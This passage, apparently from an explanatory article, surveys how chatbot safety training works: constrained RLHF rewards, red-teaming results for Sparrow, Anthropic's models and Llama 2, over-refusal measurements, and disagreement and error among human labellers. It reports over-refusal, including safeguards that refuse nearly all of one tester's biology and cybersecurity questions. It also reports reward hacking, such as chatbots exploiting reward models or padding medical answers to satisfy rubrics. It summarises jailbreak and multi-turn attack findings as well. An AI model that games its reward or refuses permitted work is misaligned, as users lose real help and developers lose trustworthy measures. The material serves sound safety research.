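The developer chooses d, and a larger value makes the limit stricter. To enforce the limit, the training program uses a Lagrange multiplier, a weight written λ that is never negative. In effect the chatbot earns r − λC for each reply, and λ itself changes during training. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that handle images as well as text, gives the update as:

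log λ(new) = log λ + α × λ × J

J is the average cost plus d, and α sets the step size. If λ is 1 and α is 0.1, λ rises to about 1.05 when J is 0.5 and falls to about 0.95 when J is −0.5.

Suppose replies A and B have rewards of 1.2 and 0.4 as before, and costs of +1 and −1. With λ at 0.1, A scores 1.1 and B scores 0.5, so training favours A, the harmful reply. But if the chatbot's average cost is over the limit, λ keeps rising, and once it passes 0.4, B scores higher. When the average cost is below the limit, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more.

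The limit applies only to the average cost, which is a weakness. Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint to cover every possible reply, but they relaxed it because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that. If nine replies have a cost of −1 and a tenth has a cost of 5, the average is −0.4 and the chatbot passes with d at zero. Other replies can therefore mask a violation, as other rules could in Sparrow's formula. Because all 14 categories share a single cost, the developer also has no direct way to be stricter about one rule than another.

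A later method, HC-RLHF, replaces the limit on the average with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026). That paper's own method balances reward against cost while the model is writing, without changing the model's parameters. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes replacing the learned multiplier with a fixed penalty.

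### What developers described in 2025 and 2026

Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI all say in recent accounts that they score replies separately for helpfulness and safety, though in different ways. None of the three methods they describe for combining the scores in 2025 uses a learned multiplier.

Meta's approach still resembled Llama 2's. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used a Bradley–Terry model for helpfulness and a separate safety model trained on comparisons of replies to adversarial prompts. Each reward model scored replies to its own set of prompts, much as Llama 2 had used tags to send some prompts to the safety model. The researchers weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and kept a penalty for drifting. They describe no counterpart to Llama 2's 0.15 threshold, which had let the safety score override helpfulness on untagged prompts.

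They also added a third reward model, which predicted whether a user would mark a reply with a heart. Users seldom hearted refusals, so the model sometimes gave justified refusals low scores. Filtering the data helped only slightly, so the researchers relied on the safety reward, which was based on labels from trained annotators, to counteract the problem.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, also describes sending each request to one of two reward models. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of replies judged by another model. The safety model learned from replies to 106,000 prompts, with each reply labeled "safe" or "unsafe". The safety model is similar to Sparrow's rule model, except that it gives one verdict for the whole set of safety guidelines. It also evaluates the chatbot's reasoning, while the helpfulness model evaluates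 only the final answer.

DeepSeek kept a drift penalty with a weight of 0.001. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training with them led the chatbot to exploit the reward model.

OpenAI used a product in training. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the reward behind GPT-5's responses to safety-related requests:

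R = h × s

The helpfulness score h and the safety score s both range from 0 to 1. Helpfulness covers direct help with the request and indirect help, such as a clear refusal with a safe alternative. A reply gets a safety score of 1 if it fully complies with the policy and 0 if it is a severe or definite violation.

This formula avoids Sparrow's dilution. OpenAI assigns each prompt to a safety category with its own written specification, so the safety score doesn't average the relevant rule with 22 irrelevant ones. If reply A gets a safety score of 0, its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A bare refusal also gets a low reward, because its low helpfulness score lowers the product. The reward therefore favors a safe, helpful answer over a bare refusal, which Llama 2's safety score alone did not necessarily do.

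A reply with a minor violation can receive a higher reward than a fully compliant one. For example, a reply with a helpfulness score of 1 and a safety score of 0.7 receives 0.7, while a fully compliant reply with a helpfulness score of 0.6 receives 0.6. This follows from Yuan and colleagues' decision to make the penalty grow with severity, and it means that the boundaries between minor and severe violations need as much care as the rules.

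DeepSeek has since moved further from the original method. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company no longer uses conventional reward models that output a single score. For tasks without an automatic check, it uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer, and trains the chatbot itself to judge replies. The company says this needs only a small set of human labels. In the final phase, the final model now learns from specialist models instead of through reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks.

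Rubrics, like Sparrow's rules, divide a judgement into many small checks, and developers usually add the results together. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests the effect of this scoring in medicine. In the standard method, an AI judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. The researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming one more medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless rewording could change it.

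A chatbot's score on the criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1 after training on this reward. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria, written by doctors, for whether an answer got the main decision right. When a user wrote that her baby had a fever, the chatbot's answer was almost 11,000 characters long and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

The researchers then grouped related criteria and gave credit for a group only if the answer met all of them. This recovered a third of the loss without rewording the criteria, whereas shortening the answers recovered almost none. Their full method, which also cancels a group's credit for specified failures, raised the score on the doctors' criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's score. An AI judge, not a doctor, decided whether answers met the criteria.

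Nobody has reported trying this on a set of conduct rules like Sparrow's, and *RUBAS* (2026), which applies rubrics to the safety of AI agents, calls that area underexplored. The same calculation would still work for such rules. Sparrow's rule on financial advice belonged to a category of seven. With yes-or-no verdicts and equal weights, breaking it would reduce the rule reward by about 4% under a plain average. The reduction would be about 30% if the chatbot earned credit for the category only by following all seven rules. The chatbot could still make up some of that loss in other categories, because the reward would still add the categories together.

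## What this training changes in the model

Developers test whether the rewards work by having people probe the model again after training. The most informative published results date from 2022 and 2023. The models are long out of date, but the results are still useful because the researchers sometimes changed only one part of the training.

### Sparrow with parts of the training removed

Sparrow's violation rate was 8%, and the original model's was about 24%, based on DeepMind's comparison, so the full method prevented about two-thirds of violations. Some of that reduction may be due to reranking rather than training.

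Comparisons with versions missing parts of the method showed that preference scores alone made violations more common, while rule scores and probing conversations each made them rarer. The probing sessions therefore helped both by supplying labels for the rule scores and by giving the model conversations to practice on.

Preference training probably raised violations because people like many of the things the rules forbid. A worried user would often rather have a diagnosis than a suggestion to see a doctor, and a rater who has not read the rule on medical advice may well prefer the diagnosis too.

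The full method lowered the violation rate for most rules, but not for those on stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, microaggressions and insults. The causes that Glaese and colleagues suspected include persuasive search results, which fit the rules on advice, and too little data, which fits the rules on insults and stereotypes.

Protecting the testers caused the shortage of data, because the model has less to learn from when testers skip a rule they find upsetting. For legal advice, the explanation may instead be that raters had seldom found that rule broken in the training data, so there was little room for improvement, and a small improvement would have been hard to detect.

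Meta's model had a similar weakness a year later. *Llama 2* reports relatively more violations for unqualified medical, financial and legal advice than for crime or hate, partly because the model sometimes left out a disclaimer.

### Models trained without harm labels

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained some models only on comparisons in which workers had chosen the more helpful reply, and others on those plus comparisons from probing sessions. The helpful-only models were far easier to provoke into harmful replies. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, describes the same two types of model and calls the type trained on both sets of comparisons significantly more harmless.

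A reward model trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful of two replies, and one trained mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful one. In these data, the more helpful reply was usually also the more harmful one, so a chatbot rewarded only for helpfulness learns to assist with harmful requests too, such as help with a bank robbery. Reward models trained on both kinds of comparison could learn to judge both, and larger ones were less sensitive to the exact mixture.

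This is fairly direct evidence that the harm labels mattered. But the probing sessions supplied conversation openings as well as labels, and the helpful-only models were trained without either. Only Sparrow's ablation separates the effect of the labels from that of the openings.

The harm labels also came almost entirely from attacks on early models. According to Bai and colleagues, about 42,000 of the 44,000 harmlessness comparisons came from conversations with the first model they deployed, and the other 2,000 from models that filtered their replies through a reward model. For about five weeks, the researchers then gave workers updated RLHF models, roughly once a week, and collected 22,000 more comparisons, all about helpfulness. The final models were harder to provoke than the helpful-only ones, even though none of the harm labels came from probing earlier RLHF models.

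### Four kinds of model at three sizes

Ganguli and colleagues had crowdworkers attack four types of model, each at three sizes (2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters). Attacks on one of these twelve models supplied the training data, and each of the other eleven received between 1,151 and 3,081 attacks.

| Type of model | How it used the workers' labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Not at all | Baseline |
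| Prompted with 14 sample conversations | Not at all | Little different from the plain model |
| Rejection sampling | A reward model picked the 2 least harmful of 16 replies | Hardest to attack, but often evasive |
| RLHF | The reward model's scores trained the chatbot | Safer with size by the reward model's scores, but not clearly by workers' ratings |

The paper's main finding is that RLHF models get harder to attack as they grow, while the other model types show no trend. This finding is based on scores from the reward model. The workers' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with size for any model type.

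The scores are weak evidence here, because the RLHF chatbots had been trained to get high scores from that kind of reward model. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that they expected good scores by design. Bai and colleagues had a related problem. When workers compared snapshots of their models from during training, the models had improved a great deal, but not in line with the reward models' predictions. Each larger chatbot was also trained with a larger reward model, so the trend with size could come from a more capable chatbot, a better reward model or both.

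Rejection sampling shows the labels' effect more clearly. At each size, the prompted model and the rejection-sampling model were the same chatbot with the same parameters, but the second wrote 16 replies and a reward model trained on workers' choices discarded 14 of them. Workers rated their attacks on the rejection-sampling model as less successful, and software also detected the difference. The labels therefore reduced harmful replies even without reinforcement learning. The reward model was also trained on helpfulness comparisons, so the reduction can't be attributed to the harm labels alone.

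Tests that use a fixed list of prompts may miss weaknesses that human testers find. In Anthropic's earlier work, prompting models with the 14 sample conversations made them less toxic on a fixed list of prompts, but it made no noticeable difference against people who could adapt their attacks. Ganguli and colleagues thought the fixed prompts might have been less adversarial than the human testers.

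Neither rejection sampling nor RLHF made a model safe. Average scores improved, but the distributions still had long tails of harmful replies. In one published conversation, an RLHF model kept helping with a harmful request, making up some of the information, before it refused.

### Llama 2 over several rounds

Over 350 people took part in Meta's red-teaming of Llama 2, including contractors, employees and specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and election fraud. To measure progress, Meta counted how many prompts per person per hour produced a violating reply in each exercise. For the version with 7 billion parameters, this rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds, so the average time a tester needed to find a failure rose from about 33 minutes to more than two hours.

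That is a fourfold improvement, but *Llama 2* gives no margin of error and no matching figures for the larger models. The improvement also can't be credited to the testers' labels alone, because between rounds Meta trained the chatbot on safe replies written by annotators, ran RLHF with a safety reward model, and taught the chatbot to answer risky prompts as if each came after an instruction to be responsible.

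Meta also retested prompts that had succeeded in earlier rounds, and each new candidate model handled about 90% of them safely on average. Meta used data from these exercises for training, so some of those prompts had probably been in the training set. The result shows that the repairs mostly held, but it is weak evidence of how the models would handle new attacks.

Meta ran two further experiments that isolated the effect of safety data more carefully. In the first, a model trained on adversarial prompts during reinforcement learning scored higher on safety than one trained without them, and about the same on helpfulness. In the second, Meta trained six models on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, adding anywhere from none to all of about 100,000 safety examples. With more safety data, the average safety score rose and fewer replies had very low safety scores, while the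 average helpfulness score stayed level. All of these scores came from Meta's own reward models, so the scores have much the same weakness as Anthropic's.

### The cost in refusals and lost helpfulness

A chatbot can achieve a violation rate of zero by refusing everything, which takes far less skill than answering ordinary questions well. To measure the resulting imbalance, Bai and colleagues tested a 52-billion-parameter chatbot at intervals during training. It answered prompts it had not trained on, some from helpfulness sessions and some from probing sessions. They scored its replies with the reward model and compared them with the reward model's scores for the replies that workers had originally judged. The chatbot's harmlessness scores had climbed to the extreme upper end of that range, where the reward model had little training data, while its helpfulness scores were still well inside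 it. The researchers concluded that they had trained too hard for harmlessness and not hard enough for helpfulness, and expected such a chatbot to be very difficult to red-team but not very helpful.

The training did not make large models less capable in general. Bai and colleagues tested models on seven sets of questions, including trivia, reading and school science. Small models got worse after RLHF, but when given no worked examples, those with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved on every test except one on trivia. The main loss was that large models became less likely to answer.

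Meta measured over-refusal directly by training a classifier to detect refusals in the model's responses to two sets of harmless requests. The model trained with all the safety data refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests. It refused much more often on a second set of 210 requests that Meta wrote to look dangerous, such as a request for the recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack, sometimes because of words like "bomb". Over-refusal rose on both sets as Meta added safety data, although the helpfulness reward model's scores had shown no decline.

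An overall average can hide over-refusal that is concentrated among particular people. A model that wrongly refuses only 1 in 2,000 requests overall may refuse far more from a pharmacist or crime novelist if half their questions resemble forbidden ones. Violation rates can also mislead, because a model that gives short replies has fewer chances to break a rule. In Meta's tests, the rival model Falcon had a violation rate similar to that of one Llama 2 model but much lower overall ratings, because its replies were usually only a sentence or two long.

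Developers in 2026 still face a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and helping with legitimate ones. Anthropic reports that, in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more legitimate ones.

Many refusals that users now meet come from separate safeguards rather than the chatbot's training. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that pass some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says these sometimes catch harmless requests but trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Outside testers met them far more often in certain fields. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Vals AI, a testing company, saw refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, evaluators counted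 refusals on about 35% of tasks. Changing the teachers' labels would not fix this, because the safeguards are separate from the chatbot those labels train.

Anthropic can adjust such safeguards without retraining the chatbot. It says the safeguards on Fable 5.1 block fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5's did at launch, though they still trigger more readily than those on Claude Opus 5.

### What a falling violation rate can show

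A violation rate can fall because the model improved or because the testers ran out of ideas. The usual safeguard is to have people probe old and new models during the same period without knowing which is which, so that a tired tester does equally badly on both. Sparrow's developers rotated models among raters, and Ganguli and colleagues assigned them at random. Meta's hourly figures lack this safeguard because they come from exercises spread over several months. Their fall from 1.8 to 0.45 could therefore overstate the model's improvement, or understate it if the testers got better with practice.

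Random assignment does not help if the model has learned the testers' style. For example, testers might use familiar tricks in 80 of every 100 conversations and unusual ones in the other 20, with each kind working 25% of the time. If training cuts the success rate of the familiar tricks to 3% and leaves the other rate unchanged, the overall violation rate drops from 25% to 7.4%, which is close to what happened with Sparrow. But a newcomer who knows only the unusual tricks still succeeds 25% of the time.

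Anthropic's study was open to this problem because a small group of workers produced most of the attacks. Attacks on the prompted model supplied the harm labels for the RLHF and rejection-sampling models, and people from the same pool then attacked those models. Ganguli and colleagues repeated their analysis with adjustments for each worker's skill and for the most prolific workers, and the main results held. This rules out the possibility that the results came from a chance imbalance of strong and weak attackers across the models. The repeated analysis can't show how well the models would have resisted attacks from other people, and Anthropic's own staff found a successful kind of attack, based on role-play, that was missing from the workers' data.

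Defenders of the method can reply that developers repeat the cycle for this reason. Once the familiar tricks stop working, testers have to find new ones, and the next round of training covers those too. Bai and colleagues have good evidence that fresh data helps. They trained one model on about 44,000 comparisons from their first chatbot and another on the same number drawn equally from three generations of chatbots, with identical settings. Workers clearly preferred the second model. However, the experiment covered only helpfulness, so it supports the general principle but doesn't test whether it applies to probing.

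Meta's next model, Llama 3, is a better test of whether repeating the cycle uncovers new failures. All the red-teaming for Llama 2 had targeted replies in English, although testers could write in other languages. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes further rounds that also covered other languages, long documents and extended conversations. Testers found that less common languages could produce violations because the model had too little safety training in them. They also got many early versions to violate policy over several turns. The repeated rounds did uncover new failures, in areas where Meta had changed what testers tried. Another round of English prompts from the same people would have been unlikely to find the gaps in other languages.

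In a more convincing test, the developer would train on one group of testers' conversations, then have a second group, who had never used any version of the model, probe the old and new versions side by side. If the violation rate fell as much for the second group as for the first, the model would have learned something more general than the first group's habits. Ouyang and colleagues did something like this with preference labels when they hired a second group to judge InstructGPT. Neither Ganguli and colleagues nor *Llama 2* describes a similar split for probing.

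Even an accurate violation rate is a poor guide to how often a determined attacker will succeed. If each conversation with Sparrow has an independent 8% chance of producing a violation, someone who tries ten times has a 57% chance of getting at least one. At the original model's 24% rate, the chance is 94%. Sparrow's training would have spared most casual users a bad reply but only delayed someone who kept trying. In practice, attempts are not independent, and a person who learns from each failure should do better than 57%.

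### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent developer reports mostly compare a new model with its predecessor. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests taken from real use and human red-teaming. It also refuses fewer harmless requests, so the gain in safety did not come from refusing more of everything. Like Meta's 90% figure, this result seems to show how the model handles attacks people have already thought of, since OpenAI drew the requests from existing conversations.

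OpenAI also retested Astra against jailbreaks (methods of getting around a model's restrictions) that testers had found earlier. It says it also tested rigorously for new attacks, both internally and externally, and ran new rounds of probing with its own automated attackers.

Newer models do not always improve on every subject. Anthropic found very low over-refusal in Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on requests related to its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias, but the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors. Anthropic largely dealt with these problems by changing the claude.ai system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation on the site. A test on claude.ai after that change would show an improvement that did not come from any teacher's labels. People who use the model through other software would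 presumably not benefit.

Independent tests cover more companies, but they tend to use automated attacks instead of human testers. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) used a platform from Aymara AI that turns written policies into adversarial prompts and scores the replies with an AI rater. Average safety scores across ten topics ranged from 52.4% for the worst model to 86.2% for the best. Developers were therefore getting very different results in 2025, but the test did not measure how the models would fare against people who could adapt their attacks. Anthropic's prompted model had produced disappointing results against such people in 2022.

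None of these recent comparisons isolates the effect of the human labels. GPT-6 Astra differs from GPT-5.6 Sol in more than its labels, and OpenAI credits its resistance to jailbreaks partly to new training techniques. To measure the labels' effect, a developer would have to train a current model twice, once with the labels and once without, and have people probe both versions. The clearest published results of that kind are still those for Sparrow and Anthropic's 2022 models. Those models were much less safe to begin with, so the same labels might improve a current model less.

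## Disagreement, careless work and cheating in the labels

A reward model learns from its labels even when they are wrong. Labelers disagree with one another, lose concentration and sometimes cheat, and developers seldom publish how often. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers that found most gave no agreement statistics in their methods sections.

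### How often teachers agree

In *BeaverTails*, a sister project of Safe RLHF, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had more than 70 crowdworkers judge a chatbot's answers to provocative questions. On average, 3.34 people labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. Crowdworkers also ranked the answers separately for harmlessness and helpfulness.

*Paved with True Intents* (2026) gives a more recent figure for agreement among people who judged whether users' requests were harmful. The researchers expected only moderate agreement because they chose borderline requests that a strong safety classifier had got wrong.

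The percentages in the table show how often two judgements matched. Kappa corrects for matches expected by chance, so 0 means agreement at chance level and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Source | Judgement | Judges | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Which reply is better | Screened labellers | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Which reply is better | Unscreened labellers | 77.3% |
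| Bai and colleagues | Which reply is more helpful or more harmful | Researchers and crowdworkers | About 63% |
| Ji and colleagues | Is the answer safe? | Crowdworkers | 81.7% |
| Ji and colleagues | Which answer is more helpful | Crowdworkers | 62.4% |
| Ji and colleagues | Which answer is less harmful | Crowdworkers | 60.9% |
| Ganguli and colleagues | How successful was the attack? (0 to 4) | The attacker and three reviewers | Kappa 0.32 |
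| Ganguli and colleagues | Did the attack succeed? (3 or 4) | The attacker and three reviewers | Kappa 0.49 |
| Ganguli and colleagues | Did the attack succeed? (3 or 4) | Three reviewers only | Kappa 0.55 |
| *Paved with True Intents* | Is the request harmful? | Two or more annotators per request | Kappa 0.55 |

Ouyang and colleagues described their agreement rates as quite high. For comparison, they noted that researchers in OpenAI's earlier work on summaries had agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

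The figure from Bai and colleagues comes from only about 320 comparisons, which they suspected were unrepresentative. Their largest reward model, trained on the crowdworkers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. This may be because a model fitted to thousands of choices can average out some individual mistakes.

The BeaverTails crowdworkers were much more consistent when they judged one answer than when they compared two. Some of the inconsistency in comparisons hardly matters, because two answers can be almost equally good. But the 60.9% consistency for harmlessness is still surprisingly low. The crowdworkers saw a safety label next to each answer and had to rank safe answers above unsafe ones, which should have settled many of the comparisons in advance.

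### Correcting for chance

Suppose two teachers label the same 100 conversations. Both flag 10 as violations, both clear 75, the first alone flags 7, and the second alone flags 8. They agree on 85% of the conversations, but mostly on ones they both cleared. Two people who rarely flag anything would agree on most conversations even without reading them.

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with this chance level:

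κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The first teacher flags 17 conversations in all and the second flags 18. If they had flagged at random at these rates, they would both have flagged about 3% of the conversations (0.17 × 0.18) and both cleared about 68% (0.83 × 0.82). Chance agreement is therefore 71%, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.48. This is consistent with the flags alone, where the second teacher agrees with only 10 of the first teacher's 17.

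Kappa also depends on how common violations are. If the teachers still disagree on 15 conversations, split 7 to 8, but both flag 42 and both clear 43, they again agree on 85% and kappa is 0.70. If they both flag just one and both clear 84, they still agree on 85%, but kappa drops to 0.04. The same teachers can therefore look less reliable when the chatbot is safer. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement next to the corrected figures for this reason.

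Ganguli and colleagues used Fleiss's kappa, a version for more than two people. Krippendorff's alpha, which Sparrow's developers used, also works when labels are missing, so it suits projects where each person labels only part of the data. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains that alpha falls below zero when people disagree systematically, for example when one person tends to give high marks to items that another marks low.

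Roughly converting the BeaverTails agreement rates to kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, makes the gap between them clearer. About 55% of the safety labels were "unsafe", so if everyone flagged at that rate, kappa would be about 0.63. For the harmlessness comparisons, where chance agreement is 50%, kappa would be about 0.22.

### Unclear rules, different values and inattention

A developer can't tell from a low kappa what to fix. Teachers may be reading an unclear rule in different ways, they may understand the rule but disagree about what is harmful, or they may not be paying attention. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, argue that developers need to separate causes like these because each calls for a different response.

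They tested their method on a dataset made for studying disagreement, which Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe in *DICES Dataset*. In its conversations, people try to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In the part the paper describes most fully, 123 people in the US each rated all 350 conversations, whereas most projects use three to five raters per conversation. The dataset's creators aimed for equal numbers of raters from several age and ethnic groups. Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and other policy matters, and a single "yes" marked the conversation as unsafe.

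Oesterling and colleagues fitted a short list of if-then rules to each rater's labels. A rule might predict "unsafe" whenever a user makes a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject. They then compared each rater's list with one fitted to labels from Google's safety experts.

**Unclear rules.** Some raters flagged replies in which the chatbot changed the subject without objecting to what the user had said. Others flagged friendly follow-up questions about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled these replies safe, but the policy did not clearly cover either case. A developer can fix this by adding a ruling and relabelling the affected conversations.

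A third group of raters flagged harmless replies because the user had been offensive, although they were supposed to judge only the chatbot's last reply. Oesterling and colleagues treat this as a misunderstanding to be fixed with better training. Clearer instructions might also help.

Labels can also be unreliable when one question combines two judgements. Ji and colleagues also had people rank answers by a blend of helpfulness and harmlessness. With GPT-4 as the judge, a chatbot trained on the blended rankings beat the original model on harmlessness in 69% of comparisons. A chatbot trained on separate rankings did so in 83%. The researchers attributed the gap to the ambiguity of the blended question, but the two chatbots were also trained by different methods, so the labels may explain only part of it.

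Raters sometimes disagree because their values or experience differ. In one DICES conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot talked kindly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Raters with a college education considered this unsafe, while those with a high-school education or less considered it safe. These raters understood the conversations but disagreed about how firmly a chatbot should correct people and when it should give practical health advice. Oesterling and colleagues caution that such group patterns can't predict what any individual will think, and they do not claim that age or education causes the differences.

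Experts disagree too. Jafari and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 replies from four chatbots to invented users with mental health problems. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together going through the scales and discussing practice cases. They then scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy and the severity of potential harm. Reliability was measured with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the replies. Values below 0.40 count as poor, and the psychiatrists' scores reached 0.27 overall and between 0.09 and 0.30 on the individual factors.

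The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least about replies to people with ADHD. In interviews, one said to check first whether a reply could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make a person close the chat and not try again. The third stressed that advice suited to one culture could be wrong for another.

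The psychiatrists disagreed most about "boundaries", meaning how clearly the chatbot stated its limits. The third psychiatrist scored 332 of the 360 replies a 2, and explained in the interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the chatbot was an AI and not a professional. The first was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the replies that the first scored a 4, the third scored 96% a 2.

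Jafari and colleagues treat this as a conflict of values that better measurement can't resolve, which seems too strong for this factor. The scale could have stated whether a reminder was necessary, and the psychiatrists could then have applied that rule consistently even if they disagreed with it. But whoever chose the rule would have had to favour one psychiatrist's view of what a chatbot is for. Oesterling and colleagues make the same general point, that clarifying an ambiguous policy often means taking a side.

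When the developer has no reason to take a side, it can preserve the range of opinions by storing every label with some information about who gave it. If 30% of labelers object to a reply, for example, the developer can decide later whether that is too many. The threshold might be lower for hate speech than for flat-Earth arguments.

**Inattention.** Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 raters for poor work. Some had finished suspiciously fast and others had given every conversation the same label. The usual remedy is to audit people's work and discard what fails, but this can change whose opinions remain. In this case, the audit removed 5 of the 62 women and 14 of the 61 men.

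Raters with firm views can also look careless in an audit. On the boundaries scale, the third psychiatrist gave the same score to 92% of replies, which is close to the pattern that got DICES raters removed. The psychiatrist's reason came out only in the interview. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they need better ways to separate sincere disagreement from rater error and badly designed tasks. Oesterling and colleagues describe the ratings of all 123 people, so some of the misunderstandings they found may come from raters whom Aroyo's team had rejected.

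Asking for written reasons, as STAR did, is one way to tell the causes apart, but it takes time, and people's explanations don't always match how they decided. Giving a labeler the same conversation twice, some weeks apart, would take less work. Someone with an unusual view should give the same answer both times, while someone who isn't reading often won't.

### What a majority vote loses

Developers usually settle disagreements between labelers by majority vote. This works well for random mistakes. If three labelers each have an independent 80% chance of being right, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

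A majority vote helps less when people make the same mistake. *BabelSafe* (2026), a test of chatbot safety in 13 language settings, took a sample of difficult replies and had ten people judge each one against a specific rule. Individually, they agreed with the dataset's label 72.6% of the time. The majority agreed with it on 82.7% of replies, with ties counted as disagreement. If all the replies had been equally hard and people had erred independently, the majority would have agreed with it on about 89%. So on some replies, most people rejected the dataset's label. They may have been right, because a language model had produced the labels.

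DICES shows that a much bigger crowd doesn't remove this problem. The majority of raters disagreed with the safety experts on 34% of conversations. Nearly all of these, 30% of the total, were conversations that the experts called unsafe and the majority called safe. A developer that trained a reward model on the majority's labels would have taught it to approve replies that its own experts rejected. The experts write the guidelines for raters, so they presumably knew what the rules meant, but that doesn't make them better judges of what people find harmful.

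Voting also hides how close the result was. A conversation that 49% of raters consider unsafe gets the same "safe" label as one that nobody considers unsafe. When the objectors mostly come from one group, the labels used to train the reward model don't show that the group objected. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in DICES had some rules of their own that identified conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority did not.

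They suggest adding these rules to the majority's, so that a conversation counts as unsafe if either set flags it. In their method, rules can only make a conversation more likely to be flagged. Adding every group's objections would therefore lead to more and more flagging, and a chatbot trained on the result could refuse many things most people want.

### How errors spread into rates and rewards

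Suppose 8% of 1,000 probing conversations contain a violation. Teachers catch 80% of these violations and wrongly flag 5% of the other conversations.

| | Conversations | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violations | 80 | 64 | 16 |
| No violation | 920 | 46 | 874 |
| Total | 1,000 | 110 | 890 |

The measured violation rate is 11% instead of the true 8%. Of the 110 flags, 46 (about 42%) are false, even though the labelers get 94% of the conversations right. False flags are this common because harmless conversations outnumber violations by more than eleven to one.

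Now suppose that training halves the true rate to 4%. The same teachers flag 32 real violations and 48 harmless conversations, so the measured rate falls only from 11% to 8%, and 60% of the flags are false. Even a perfect chatbot would appear to break the rules in 5% of conversations. If the developer knows how often its teachers err, it can correct for this:

true rate = (measured rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

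With a measured rate of 11%, this gives (0.11 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 8%. The developer has to get the error rates from an audit, and a small mistake in them can noticeably change the result. If it believed that teachers wrongly flagged 4% of harmless conversations instead of 5%, it would calculate a true rate of about 9.2%.

The same error rates make a much larger share of flags false when a rule is rarely broken. Sparrow's raters found the rule against claiming feelings broken in 41% of ratings and the rule on legal advice broken in 8%. At the error rates in this example, about 6% of the flags for the first rule would have been false, compared with about 60% for the second. The real error rates were probably different and probably varied by rule, but false flags may be one more reason why training failed to reduce violations of the rule on legal advice.

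If the 46 false flags are scattered at random, the reward model learns to rate every harmless reply as slightly more likely to be a violation, which hardly affects how it ranks them. The flags do more harm if they come from a shared habit, such as flagging every mention of a medicine, because the reward model then learns to do the same.

Preference labels suffer in another way. Suppose people who choose carefully prefer reply A to reply B 90% of the time, and then 15% of the labels get flipped at random. The share of labels that favour A becomes:

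0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78

In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds, log(P / (1 − P)). The gap falls from 2.20 when P is 90% to 1.27 when P is 78%. The reward model still ranks A above B, but the chatbot gains much less by writing A. If the drift penalty stays the same, training will move the chatbot less towards replies like A.

Collecting more labels doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the 78%. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant doesn't fully help either, since large gaps shrink more than small ones. The gap shrinks by 30% when the true preference is 60%, and by 42% when it is 90%. Even if everyone who chose carefully preferred A, only 85% of the labels would favour it, so the gap could never exceed 1.73. Random flips therefore most obscure the difference between an acceptable reply and a dreadful one, which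 is the difference that matters most for a behaviour policy.

### Teachers who use AI

When a teacher pastes a conversation into a chatbot and copies its verdict, the company gets AI feedback and records it as human.

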